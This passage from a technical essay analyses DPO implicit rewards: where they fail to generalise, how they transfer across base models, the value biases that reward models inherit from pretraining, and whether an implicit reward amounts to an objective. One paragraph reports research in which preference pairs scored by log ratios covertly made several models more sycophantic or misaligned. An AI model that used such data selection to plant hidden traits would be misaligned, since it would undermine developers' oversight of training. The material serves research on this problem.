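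When representations are fixed and each answer is a single token, the implicit reward does not generalise to unseen answers at all. Each training step changes only the network's output weights for the two tokens in the pair. Two tokens that never appeared in training keep their weights and always receive equal implicit rewards, so accuracy on such pairs stays at 50 per cent. An explicit reward can still rank them correctly if the representations separate good answers from bad ones.

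Real training also changes the representations, but implicit rewards did even worse in a simple experiment. Razin and colleagues asked four small models whether they agreed with various statements, and trained them to prefer four ways of agreeing to four ways of disagreeing. Explicit and implicit rewards both ranked these answers perfectly, including on new prompts. When the answers were reworded, the explicit rewards were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 per cent of the time, meaning they nearly always ranked disagreement above agreement.

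Two further experiments ruled out other causes. The gap remained when the explicit reward used the representations of all intermediate tokens, as an implicit reward does, and when the implicit reward left out the reference model. Methods such as SimPO, which use no reference model, are therefore unlikely to avoid the problem.

Suppose developers train two versions of a model to agree, using a different list of phrases for each. The two implicit rewards might rank the same pair of test answers in opposite orders, even though the developers wanted the same behavior both times. Testing several wordings of each answer would reveal this. If the difference between versions changes sign from one wording to the next, it is probably due to phrasing.

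### How a preferred answer loses probability

In the earlier experiment with "No" and "Never", training made the preferred answer much less likely but still lowered the loss, because the rejected answer's probability fell by a larger factor. If β is 0.1 and the log-probability falls by 10 for the preferred answer and by 30 for the rejected one, the difference in implicit reward is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The loss then falls from 0.69 to 0.13, even though the preferred answer is only 1/22,000 as likely as before.

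A single training step can already have this effect. Let g⁺ be the gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability, meaning the direction in which a change of parameters would raise it fastest, and let g⁻ be the same for the rejected answer. A small step moves the parameters in the direction g⁺ − g⁻. Apart from a common factor, the log-probabilities change by

g⁺·g⁺ − g⁺·g⁻ for the preferred answer and g⁺·g⁻ − g⁻·g⁻ for the rejected one.

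The first change minus the second is the squared length of g⁺ − g⁻, which is never negative, so the loss improves. But the preferred answer loses probability whenever g⁺·g⁻ is larger than g⁺·g⁺. For example, if g⁺ = (1, 0) and g⁻ = (2, 1), the changes are −1 and −3. The preferred answer tends to lose probability when the two answers are similar, because their gradients then point in similar directions. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reaches the same conclusion and adds that the starting probabilities of the two answers determine how large the changes are. In its experiment, the preferred answer's log-probability rose slowly and then declined, while the rejected answer's fell throughout.

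Preference pairs can also interfere with one another during training. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a test with 64 prompts. A training step on a single pair made the preferred answer and others similar in meaning more likely, made the rejected answer less likely, and hardly changed unrelated answers. When training used many pairs together, each pair affected related answers in other pairs, which may be why preferred answers lose probability in larger runs. The increase for answers similar in meaning seems to conflict with the result on reworded answers, but the similar answers may have shared many words with the preferred one.

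This effect is common enough that *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) cites eleven papers that report it. The paper also describes a tendency for the probabilities of both answers to approach zero. Two versions of a model could therefore assign exactly the same difference in implicit reward to a pair of answers, even though one version often produces the better answer and the other almost never produces either. To detect this, developers have to record the change in each answer's log-probability as well as the difference between those changes, and sample new answers to find out which ones became more likely.

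### Rewards that a network cannot represent

The theorem that every reward corresponds to some policy does not account for real networks having far fewer parameters than there are possible answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, prove that direct preference optimization then settles on the closest implicit reward the network can represent. Closeness is measured by the preferences the reward predicts, with each pair of answers weighted by how often it appears in the data.

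They illustrate the consequences with a toy network that has one parameter, θ, and three possible answers. The best, middle and worst answers have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the network gives them probabilities proportional to e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, respectively. Raising the probability of either the best or the middle answer therefore lowers the other's. The reference model has θ = 0, so all three answers are equally likely and the average reward is 1. The table shows the results at β = 1 when nearly all the comparisons concern the same two answers.

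| Answers that judges mostly compared | θ after training | Probability of best, middle and worst answer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | −2 | 0.87, 0.02, 0.12 | 1.75 |
| Best and middle | −0.5 | 0.51, 0.19, 0.31 | 1.20 |
| Middle and worst | 1 | 0.09, 0.67, 0.24 | 0.85 |

In the last row, training fits the comparisons between the middle and worst answers perfectly. But this requires a positive θ, which makes the best answer less likely and gives it the lowest implicit reward of the three. The average reward falls below the reference model's. More data would not help, since the calculation already assumes unlimited judgements and perfect training.

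Reinforcement learning with the true reward cannot fail in this way. The reference model's divergence penalty is zero, so a policy can score higher than it on the penalised objective only if the policy's average reward is higher. In this example, the best policy the toy network can represent gives the best answer about two thirds of the time.

The example is discouraging for comparing versions. All three rows have the same judges, preferences, reference model and β, yet versions from the first and last rows would have nearly opposite implicit rewards, only because the developers chose different pairs to compare. Real networks are much more flexible than a one-parameter model, and it is unclear how often they have this problem.

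Gopalan and colleagues also propose a fix called AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training answer to account for the part of the true reward that the network cannot represent. A penalty restricts these numbers to changes in reward that would not change the result of reinforcement learning, at least for small updates. In one test, they tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and measured its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions. Accuracy rose from 25.4 to 27.1 per cent with direct preference optimization and to 39.3 per cent with AuxDPO.

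After training with AuxDPO, the developers discard the extra numbers and keep the network. Ordinary direct preference optimization finds the implicit reward that best fits the comparisons, so an AuxDPO model's implicit reward can fit them no better. A better policy may therefore have an implicit reward that matches the judges' preferences less closely. Developers who switch methods between versions could mistake the improvement for a change of objective.

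### Unanimous judgements and rare answers

The Bradley–Terry model turns the share p of judges who prefer one answer into a difference in reward of ln(p / (1 − p)). The difference is 0.85 if 70 per cent prefer it, 4.6 if 99 per cent do, and infinite if all do. Preference data often contain only one judgement per pair, so even a close call looks unanimous. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the difference grows, from 0.0067 at a difference of 5 to 0.000045 at 10, and never reaches a minimum.

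The penalty strength β can't prevent this in direct preference optimization, because the difference between the two log ratios is the reward difference divided by β. If the reward difference is infinite, the log ratio difference is too, for every β. The usual two-stage method is safer because the explicit reward model's finite scores limit how far the policy can move. In practice, direct preference optimization stops after a set number of steps, so a version trained for longer on the same data may have a more extreme reward even though no judge became more certain.

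Azar and colleagues described this weakness in 2023 and proposed an alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), which gives each difference a finite target. Its loss is smallest when the difference in implicit reward is p − ½. For a pair on which 70 per cent of judges agree, this is 0.2, whereas the Bradley–Terry model gives 0.85. For a unanimous pair, it is 0.5. If two versions were trained on the same judgements, one with IPO and the other with a Bradley–Terry loss, their implicit rewards would therefore differ even if both training runs reached their optimum, and rescaling one would not make them match.

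These methods make different assumptions about how rewards lead to choices. Kallus (2025), in *Semiparametric Preference Optimization*, warns that a wrong assumption can bias the inferred rewards, and develops methods that learn a policy without assuming a particular relationship between rewards and choices. When the assumption is wrong, the choice of pairs can also affect the rewards. Suppose that judges pick the better answer 90 per cent of the time, however large the difference in quality. If they compare answer A only with B, and B only with C, the Bradley–Terry model puts A 2.2 ahead of B and B 2.2 ahead of C, so A is 4.4 ahead of C. If they instead compare A directly with C, the model puts A only 2.2 ahead.

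An answer that appears in only one comparison and happens to win it can also receive a reward that is much too high. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) gives an example in which direct preference optimization puts far too much probability on a wrong answer whenever β is at most 1/(2 log n), where n is the number of training examples. For 10,000 examples, this limit is about 0.054, which is within the range that developers use.

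The average error can be small even in such a case. In the earlier counterexample by Song and colleagues, only 5 per cent of the probability went to an answer outside the data, but the share can be far larger. Suppose that β is 1, the true reward of every answer is 0, and the implicit reward is also 0 except for one answer, where it is 20. If the reference model gives that answer once in 160,000 attempts, the mean squared error is only 0.0025. But exp(20) is about 485 million, so the best policy for this implicit reward gives the overrated answer more than 99.9 per cent of the time. A comparison based on the reference model's typical answers would probably miss the error, but even a few samples from the tuned model would reveal it.

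### Judges who want different things

Even with plentiful data and a flexible network, a single reward has to combine the preferences of many people. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, imagine a chatbot that advises American students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students, but for the poorer students this information could determine whether they can afford college.

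Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and the other 20 per cent gain 10. Mentioning it brings an average benefit of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units. But four out of five judgements favour leaving it out, so the Bradley–Terry model gives an answer that mentions the grant a reward 1.39 lower than one that doesn't. The model is fitted only to how many people prefer each answer, so the reward doesn't reflect how much they care.

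Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, if judges compare all pairs of answers equally often, the fitted rewards rank the answers as the *Borda count* voting rule would, by the average share of judges who prefer an answer to each of the others. This matches the ranking by average benefit if people's individual tastes vary in the same random way for every answer, but not in general. They also prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. These results concern the loss and the data, so they apply to both explicit and implicit rewards.

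The Borda count depends on which answers are in the data. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) points out that this is a particular problem for language models, which often produce several versions of the same answer. Suppose 60 per cent of judges prefer answer A to answer B, so A gets the higher reward. Then add a copy of B that everyone finds slightly worse than B. B beats A for 40 per cent of judges and its copy for all of them, an average of 70 per cent, while A still beats each of the others for 60 per cent. B now has the higher reward, although no one's opinion of A and B has changed. An update that samples more near-copies of some answers could reverse the implicit reward's ranking in the same way.

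Sometimes no reward fits the preferences. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that people may prefer answer A to B, B to C and C to A, because different qualities stand out in different comparisons. If each of these preferences is equally strong and equally common in the data, the best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three answers the same reward. The paper also cites a proof that identifying the groups of judges and what each group wants requires rankings of at least three answers, not just pairwise comparisons.

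Siththaranjan and colleagues measured the effect of mixing aims in HH-RLHF, a dataset in which judges compared some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They trained explicit reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4 per cent of these prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 3.7 per cent, and the one trained on both for 25.1 per cent. Changing the proportions of the two kinds of data between versions would presumably change the reward too, even if every judge gave the same verdicts as before.

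As a remedy, they trained models that output a range of possible rewards for each answer instead of a single number. A wide range indicates that judges disagree or apply different standards. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range reduced the rate of preferring harmful answers to 13.4 per cent, but also lowered accuracy on helpfulness by two percentage points. An implicit reward has no such range, because a policy gives each answer only one probability.

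### Ranking a model's own answers

Despite these weaknesses, researchers use implicit rewards in practice. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes a way to continue preference tuning without new judges. The tuned model writes several answers to each prompt, and pairs of better and worse answers, as scored by its implicit reward, serve as data for another round. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) uses the difference between the implicit rewards of two answers to estimate how difficult a pair is, and selects training data accordingly. Unlike an explicit reward model, the implicit reward changes with the policy, because the policy's own probabilities determine it. This counts as an advantage, but it also means that the reward gets worse if the policy does.

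Explicit reward models seem to judge a model's own answers better than implicit rewards do. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) reports that they classified these answers more accurately and predicted preference probabilities closer to the true ones. A version that learned from its predecessor's implicit reward will also tend to agree with it, including on its mistakes. High agreement between two such versions is therefore weak evidence that either matches what people prefer.

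### Rewards for steps of reasoning

The most ambitious use of implicit rewards is to score individual steps of a model's reasoning. A program can check whether a final answer is right, but not which step went wrong, and human labels for each step are expensive. Yuan and colleagues proposed Implicit PRM (process reward model), which learns step rewards from right-or-wrong labels for whole solutions. It adds up the implicit rewards of all the tokens in a solution and trains the model so that the sigmoid of the total predicts whether the solution is right. The reward for a step is then the sum over its tokens. Cui and colleagues used such rewards in PRIME, a reinforcement learning method that keeps updating the reward model as the policy changes.

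In *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both methods on mathematical problems. On average over five benchmarks, PRIME raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B from 28.7 to 34.4 per cent, compared with 33.5 per cent for reinforcement learning with final-answer checks alone. It also helped Qwen3-0.6B slightly (15.2 against 14.5 per cent), but did worse than final-answer checks for two small Llama models (3.9 against 4.2 per cent and 9.2 against 9.8 per cent). The step rewards thus contained some useful information, but did not reliably improve on final-answer checks alone.

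Gao and colleagues attribute the weakness to the loss, which constrains only the total reward for a solution. If a correct solution has two steps and a total reward of 4, the predicted chance of being right is 98 per cent whether the steps get 2 and 2 or 9 and −5. Training can therefore spread the reward over the tokens in many ways, and may reward features of the format that happen to accompany correct solutions. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the wrong step in a solution, the Implicit PRM based on Qwen3-0.6B had an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy) of 25.4 out of 100, while an explicit reward model that scores each token reached 38.2. The test is harder because its solutions have a different format from those in training.

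Their fix keeps the log ratio but trains it at every token. For each partial solution, they train the average reward per token so far to predict whether the solution will turn out right. This raised the ProcessBench score from 25.4 to 39.1 for Qwen3-0.6B and from 42.2 to 45.6 for Qwen3-8B. When they used the new step rewards in reinforcement learning, all four models did better than with final-answer checks alone, although the Llama models gained at most half a percentage point. A log ratio can evidently provide good information about single steps if it is trained on partial solutions.

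Right-or-wrong labels also complicate comparisons because they apply to single answers, so the prompt-dependent shift no longer cancels. As shown earlier, exp(implicit reward/β) always averages 1 over the reference model's answers, so the average reward of those answers cannot be above zero. If the reference model solves a problem on every attempt, at least one correct solution must therefore have σ(total) no higher than one half. When Gao and colleagues update their reward model during reinforcement learning, they add a term for how often the policy solves the problem, so the log ratio has to represent only how a solution compares with the others.

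For models tuned on whole answers, token-level rewards can change a lot even within one training run. *Se-DPO* (2026) compares the sizes of tokens' implicit rewards at several checkpoints with their sizes at the end of training. The overall ranking of tokens by reward size grew steadily closer to the final ranking, but the top fifth overlapped only partly with the final top fifth. In a separate run, where the model also learned a weight for each token, the early and final top fifths by weight overlapped by 33.6 per cent, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance. Two versions can therefore rank answers the same way while differing on which words make an answer better. Unless training scored individual steps, comparing the versions' rewards for whole answers is safer than comparing them token by token.

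## Whether an implicit reward carries over to another base model

Developers sometimes update a model by replacing its *base model*, the network they tune, with a newer or larger one. If an implicit reward describes an objective separate from the model it came from, adding it to a different base model should push that model towards the same kinds of answers. Researchers have tried this since 2023, mainly because it takes less compute than tuning a large model directly.

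### Adding a log ratio to another model

Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, introduced a method called emulated fine-tuning. It needs a small model before and after tuning, and a large base model. At each step of an answer, every possible next token gets the score

log π_large(token) + log π_small,tuned(token) − log π_small,base(token),

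and the method converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The last two terms are the token's contribution to the small model's implicit reward, divided by β. The method therefore applies the formula for the best policy one token at a time, with the large model as the reference model.

One of their examples is a question about where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small tuned model favours a place as the answer but can't identify the right one. The large base model's likely continuations include the right city, but also his year of birth. The small models' log ratio favours places over years, and the large model's probabilities favour the right place, so combining them gives the right answer.

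Like DeRa, emulated fine-tuning normalizes probabilities at each token instead of once over all whole answers. The two ways of normalizing both return the tuned model exactly on the base model that the log ratio came from, but their results can differ a lot on another base model.

Suppose a model can either guess the result of a calculation or work it out, correctly or incorrectly. Tuning made the small model more accurate when it works out the result, but no more likely to do so. The large base model is already accurate when it works out the result.

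| Answer | Small base model | Small tuned model | Implicit reward at β = 1 | Large base model | Reward applied to whole answers | Reward applied at every token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| Working, right result | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.47 |
| Working, wrong result | 0.40 | 0.25 | −0.47 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

When the reward applies to whole answers, the large model works out the result 68 per cent of the time, because its working usually ends in an answer with a high reward. With emulated fine-tuning, the rate stays at 50 per cent, because tuning did not change how often the small model started working. The right worked answer would then lead the guess by only 0.16 in implicit reward when measured against the large base model, compared with 0.92 in the small model. A reward can therefore appear to shrink on a new base model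 only because of how the researchers applied it.

### From small models to large ones

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on three model families, Llama, Llama 2 and Falcon, with small models of 7 billion parameters and large ones of up to 180 billion. GPT-4 judged the answers to 256 prompts from each of two datasets. Adding the small model's log ratio to the large base model produced nearly 70 per cent of the gain in factual accuracy from the small tuned model to the large one, but a smaller share of the gain in helpfulness. Adding a large model's log ratio to a small base model improved helpfulness more than accuracy.

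This supports the common view that models get most of their knowledge from pretraining and their way of answering from tuning. But if the small and large log ratios had expressed the same reward, adding either one should have made the answers about equally helpful. The accuracy figures are also rough, since GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61 per cent of the time on whether an answer contained a factual error, although GPT-4 was usually right when they disagreed.

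A further experiment used two 7-billion-parameter models, one tuned for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness, and mixed their implicit rewards in various proportions. Changing the proportions shifted the answers smoothly from one aim to the other. Applying the mixture to a 70-billion-parameter base model improved the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness, so the rewards could be combined and moved to another base model without retraining.

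In *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) used the same formula, which they called proxy tuning, and compared the results with those of directly tuned models on standard benchmarks. The table gives some of their results for Llama 2, in per cent. The log ratio came from the 7-billion-parameter chat model for the first four rows and from a model specialised in Python for the last.

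| Test | Small tuned model | Large base model (70 billion) | Large base model with the small log ratio | Large model tuned directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate on open-ended instructions | 82.5 | 3.7 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| Toxic continuations (lower is better) | 0.0 | 67.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| True and informative answers to misleading questions | 81.3 | 53.9 | 85.1 | 79.6 |
| Mathematical word problems | 23.0 | 9.6 | 32.0 | 51.8 |
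| Python functions, at least one of ten attempts correct | 68.9 | 62.0 | 70.7 | 89.2 |

On the five measures used for chat models, the transferred log ratio closed an average of 88 per cent of the gap between the large base model and its directly tuned version. Following instructions and declining to continue hateful text carried over almost completely, but the method closed only about half of the gap in mathematics and a third in programming. On a second programming benchmark, the large model with the small models' log ratio scored 50.6 per cent, below the 53.6 per cent of the small specialist alone.

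Formatting carried over too. When Liu, Han and colleagues tuned a small model on mathematical solutions that put the final answer after four hash signs, the large model did the same in more than 99.7 per cent of its answers. In word problems, the log ratio changed probabilities more than twice as much for tokens that set up an equation as for tokens that stated its result. The small model's tuning evidently affected the large model's approach to problems more than its calculations.

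Benchmark scores are weak evidence that two models have the same reward, because many different rewards could raise the same score. In *Weak-to-Strong Search*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) ran a better test by simulating judges with a known, fixed reward function. They tuned a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters on the judgements, used its log ratio to guide larger models, and scored the larger models' answers with the original reward function.

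Their method doesn't change the large model's token probabilities. In the standard setting, the large model keeps four unfinished drafts and writes four continuations of five tokens for each. The small models score the 16 results by log ratio, and the best four become the new drafts. In summarising Reddit posts, the method clearly beat emulated fine-tuning and nearly matched direct tuning of the large models. In writing positive film reviews, emulated fine-tuning did slightly better, but only after the researchers tried several multipliers for the log ratio and chose four. The true reward contains no penalty for moving away from the base model, so these results show that the direction of the reward carried over but give little evidence about its size.

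They also used the log ratio of Zephyr-7B to guide models that developers had already tuned. The win rate of Llama-3-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.4 to 37.9 per cent, although Zephyr's own win rate was about 10 per cent. Emulated fine-tuning mostly gave results between those of the weak and the strong model, and so did choosing the best of several complete answers by log ratio. Choosing between complete answers doesn't depend on how the reward is divided among tokens, so that division can't be the only reason for poor transfer. *Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization* (2024) uses a weak model's log ratio as the reward for training a stronger one.

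Later tests covered models that write out their reasoning. *RAST* (Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) took log ratios from small Qwen2.5 models trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics and added them to larger base models. On the benchmark MATH500, adding the log ratio from a 14-billion-parameter model to a 32-billion-parameter base model recovered 95 per cent of the gain from training the larger model directly. Log ratios from models with 7 billion and 1.5 billion parameters recovered 82 and 40 per cent. On the much harder AIME 2024 competition, the figures were 62, 54 and 38 per cent, in the same order. The smallest model had been trained with a different prompt format, which probably made its results worse.

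Transfer may work this well because reinforcement learning changed few of the model's token choices. When Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues gave the 32-billion-parameter base model text written by its trained version, the base model's most likely next token matched the text more than 95 per cent of the time. Most of the differences were at points where the trained model checked its work, backtracked or tried another approach.

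### From one model family to another

A new base model may differ from the old one in training data and vocabulary as well as size. In an early test, Liu, Han and colleagues trained a small Llama 2 model on recent news articles and used its log ratio to adjust GPT-3.5's answers to multiple-choice questions about current events. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 54.2 to 56.5 per cent, a much smaller gain than the small model's own, from 28.4 to 37.2 per cent.

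Tests in 2025 were more encouraging. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) handles differences in vocabulary by converting token probabilities into byte probabilities. With this method, the log ratio of a tuned 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model improved the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, and the combination also outperformed the small tuned model. *Logit Arithmetic Elicits Long Reasoning Capabilities Without Training* (2025) reports a relative gain of 21.5 per cent from adding the log ratio of a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to Qwen2.5-32B, and finds that the method also works across model families.

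In *Portable Reward Tuning*, Chijiwa, Hasegawa and colleagues (2025) present a method for reusing a reward when the base model is replaced. They train a separate reward network so that it and the old base model together reproduce the training examples, rather than tuning the base model and calculating a log ratio afterwards. They then combine the same reward network with the new base model. In tests that included a move from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5, this was about as accurate as emulated fine-tuning and needed one extra model instead of two.

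They also prove a limit on how much behaviour can change. If the KL divergence of the old base model from the new one is at most ε, the divergence between the two resulting models is at most a constant times √ε. The constant depends on the largest factor by which the reward raises the probability of any option. This factor may be modest for a single token but can reach the millions for a long answer, which makes the limit too loose to be of much use. The square root loosens it further, because a KL divergence a hundred times smaller makes the limit only ten times smaller.

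Log ratios can also affect other models through the data that they select. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, developed a method that gives each preference pair the score

log(π(y⁺ | x, s) / π(y⁺ | x)) − log(π(y⁻ | x, s) / π(y⁻ | x)),

where s is a system prompt that asks for some trait. This is a difference in implicit reward at β = 1, with the prompted model in place of a tuned one. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) used such scores to select pairs from an ordinary preference dataset, with the answers cut to 20 tokens. Direct preference optimization on the selected pairs made several different models more sycophantic or misaligned than training on random pairs did. What one model's log ratio favoured was therefore recognisable to other models, even though none of them saw the system prompt.

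### Values that come from pretraining

These experiments move a finished reward to a new base model. In practice, developers who replace a base model usually tune the new one afresh, often on the same preference data. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) show that the same data can produce different rewards on different base models.

In one study, ten leading explicit reward models, some built on Meta's Llama and some on Google's Gemma, scored single words as answers to 54 versions of a question such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Half of the versions asked for the worst thing. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of value: *agency*, which covers individual goals such as freedom and success, and *communion*, which covers relationships, love and friendship.

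Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma reward models did, and communion words lower. These differences reversed when the question asked for the worst thing. On average, the top ten words for Gemma reward models included five communion words and no agency words, while the top ten for Llama included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words. Earlier work by Christian's group compared two reward models from the same developer, trained on the same preferences. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama model to versions of "Freedom".

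The researchers found the same split in the probabilities of the underlying language models, both before and after instruction tuning. They treated the log ratio between a Llama and a Gemma model as an implicit reward, as if someone had tuned one into the other. Raw log ratios were misleading because they can be large for words that neither model would write. A word whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, while one that rises from 1 to 50 per cent has a log ratio of only 3.9. The researchers multiplied each log ratio by the average of the word's two probabilities, which gives the second word a score of about 1 and the first a score of almost zero.

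To check this measure, they trained a Gemma model to favour ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "duty", and the measure recovered them. Between the original Llama and Gemma models, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings, and the gap generally grew with model size. But a log ratio between base models mixes values with formatting habits. In the pairing of the 3-billion-parameter Llama with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma, "Freedom" had the highest score, while the asterisks that mark bold text had the lowest and "Love" the second lowest.

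In a controlled test, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap between agency and communion narrowed during the first third of training and then stayed open. With another dataset, roughly 100,000 comparisons removed most of the difference between Llama and Gemma, but a reward model built on Qwen still differed from both. Two published reward models kept a large gap after more than 630,000 comparisons, though their training method also preserved the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved its values too.

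*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar result for cognitive biases (systematic errors of judgement). When the researchers swapped instruction datasets between models, the biases depended much more on the pretrained model than on the dataset.

### Changed objectives and changed abilities

Given Christian and colleagues' finding, developers who update to a new base model and build a new reward model from it may change the training reward without changing their preference data. They could keep the old reward model, but it may inaccurately score answers that are better than any in its training data.

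Versions with different reference models can have the same implicit reward and still behave differently, so a comparison of implicit rewards can also miss values that come from the new base model. For example, the old base model might favour "Love" and the new one "Freedom". If tuning changes neither word's probability, both words have an implicit reward of zero in both versions. Developers who replace a base model therefore also need to compare the two versions directly.

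A log ratio can transfer badly even between models with the same objective. The Qwen models in Ouyang, Zhu and colleagues' experiment all learned to solve mathematical problems, but the smaller the model, the less its log ratio helped the largest one. A small model's log ratio can favour good reasoning only where the model can distinguish it from bad reasoning. Differences in ability are a likely explanation for both this result and the weak transfer of mathematics and programming in proxy tuning.

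Any of these models can write either "Love" or "Freedom", so ability cannot explain the difference. The preference data presumably contained few comparisons relevant to this choice, so the reward models kept the leanings they started with. The models differ in what they reward, although nobody intended this.

Developers could use the same contrast to interpret a disagreement between versions with different base models. Both versions would score the same prewritten answers. Some pairs should differ in ways that any model can recognise, such as asking before deleting a file or deleting it without asking. Others should require skill to judge, such as a correct proof and one with a subtle error. Disagreement only on the difficult pairs would suggest a difference in ability. Disagreement on the easy pairs would be better evidence that the reward had changed, provided the versions still disagreed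 after the developers reworded the answers.

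## Whether the implicit reward is an objective the model has

We can compare implicit rewards to check whether a model kept its objective only if these rewards are evidence about objectives. The main reason to doubt this is that every language model has an implicit reward, including models that nobody would say have a goal.

### The triviality objection

Suppose someone adds small random numbers to a model's parameters without training it. On a prompt with three possible answers, the original model gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the altered copy gives 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25. With the original as the reference model and β = 1, the copy's implicit rewards are −0.11, 0.18 and 0. The copy is the exact optimum for these rewards, as every model is for its own implicit reward. But the rewards come from random numbers, so they are no reason to think the copy aims to give the second answer.

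The full objection runs as follows:

1. Any two models that give positive probability to the same answers define an implicit reward.
2. Something that every network has cannot show that a particular network has an objective.
3. So an implicit reward cannot show that a network has an objective.
4. Comparing implicit rewards is a useful check on an update only if they show what a model's objective is.
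5. So comparing implicit rewards is not a useful check on an update.

Any two such models define a reward. Rafailov and colleagues proved that every reward corresponds to a policy, which is useful for a training method. But every policy also corresponds to some reward, however the policy came about, so the existence of an implicit reward does not show that the model has it as an objective.

The objection shows only that evidence for an objective has to come from something other than the existence of the implicit reward. A tuned model may still have an objective, and its implicit reward may still match that objective.

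### Planners and rewards

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a more general form of this problem, which arises when a machine learns what people want by watching them. People make systematic mistakes, so their behaviour depends on two unknowns. The reward function R represents what they want, and the *planner* p turns any reward function into a policy, reflecting the person's skills and biases. An observer sees only the policy, π = p(R).

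For every policy and every reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs both the planner and the reward, and some absurd explanations are about as simple as possible by this measure. For example, the person may want nothing and have a planner that produces their behaviour regardless. Or, like the brick mentioned earlier, they may get a reward for whatever they do, and always take the action with the highest immediate reward. A sensible explanation probably needs a longer program because it has to describe the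 person's biases in detail, including why irrelevant numbers seem to influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

Preferring simpler explanations also doesn't separate a sensible explanation from its opposite. A strong chess player's moves could come from someone who wants to win and is good at it, or from someone who wants to lose and is terrible at losing. Reversing both the reward and the planner gives the same moves and makes the program hardly any longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people who agree about what others want must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, which they could not have learned from observation alone.

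In the formula for the implicit reward, β and the reference model together serve as the planner, which turns any reward into a policy. Version 1 from the earlier examples gives answers A, B and C probabilities of 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. The table shows the rewards that several planners imply for version 1, shifted so that A's reward is zero.

| Assumed planner | Reward of A | Reward of B | Reward of C |
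|---|---|---|---|
| Reference probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25; β = 1 | 0 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Reference probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25; β = 0.1 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Equal reference probabilities; β = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Version 1 as its own reference model; any β | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reference probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.25; β = −1 | 0 | −0.69 | −1.39 |

If version 1 is its own reference model, habit rather than the reward explains all of its behaviour. If β is negative, the planner favours answers with low rewards, just as a chess player's wins could be explained by saying that the player wants to lose and chooses moves badly.

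Developers' training records support calling the implicit reward the objective of the tuning, at least approximately, but not the objective of the tuned network. The records contain the reference model and β used by the planner in the first row, so developers can cite them to justify that planner. But they describe how the developers tuned the network, and the tuned network need not work the same way. It does not run the reference model and reweight its answers. In reinforcement learning, the reward determines how the training algorithm changes the parameters, and the network usually doesn't receive it as an input. Training strengthens whatever calculations led to high-scoring answers. These could include a rule such as "add a caveat to medical advice", which doesn't refer to any reward.

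### Tuning as an update of beliefs

Korbak and colleagues interpret tuning as a Bayesian update of beliefs, without referring to goals. On this view, the log ratio measures how much the evidence raised or lowered the probability of an answer. For example, if a test result leads a doctor to raise the probability that a patient has measles from 10 to 40 per cent, the log ratio is ln 4, or about 1.39, but this doesn't imply that the doctor wants the patient to have measles.

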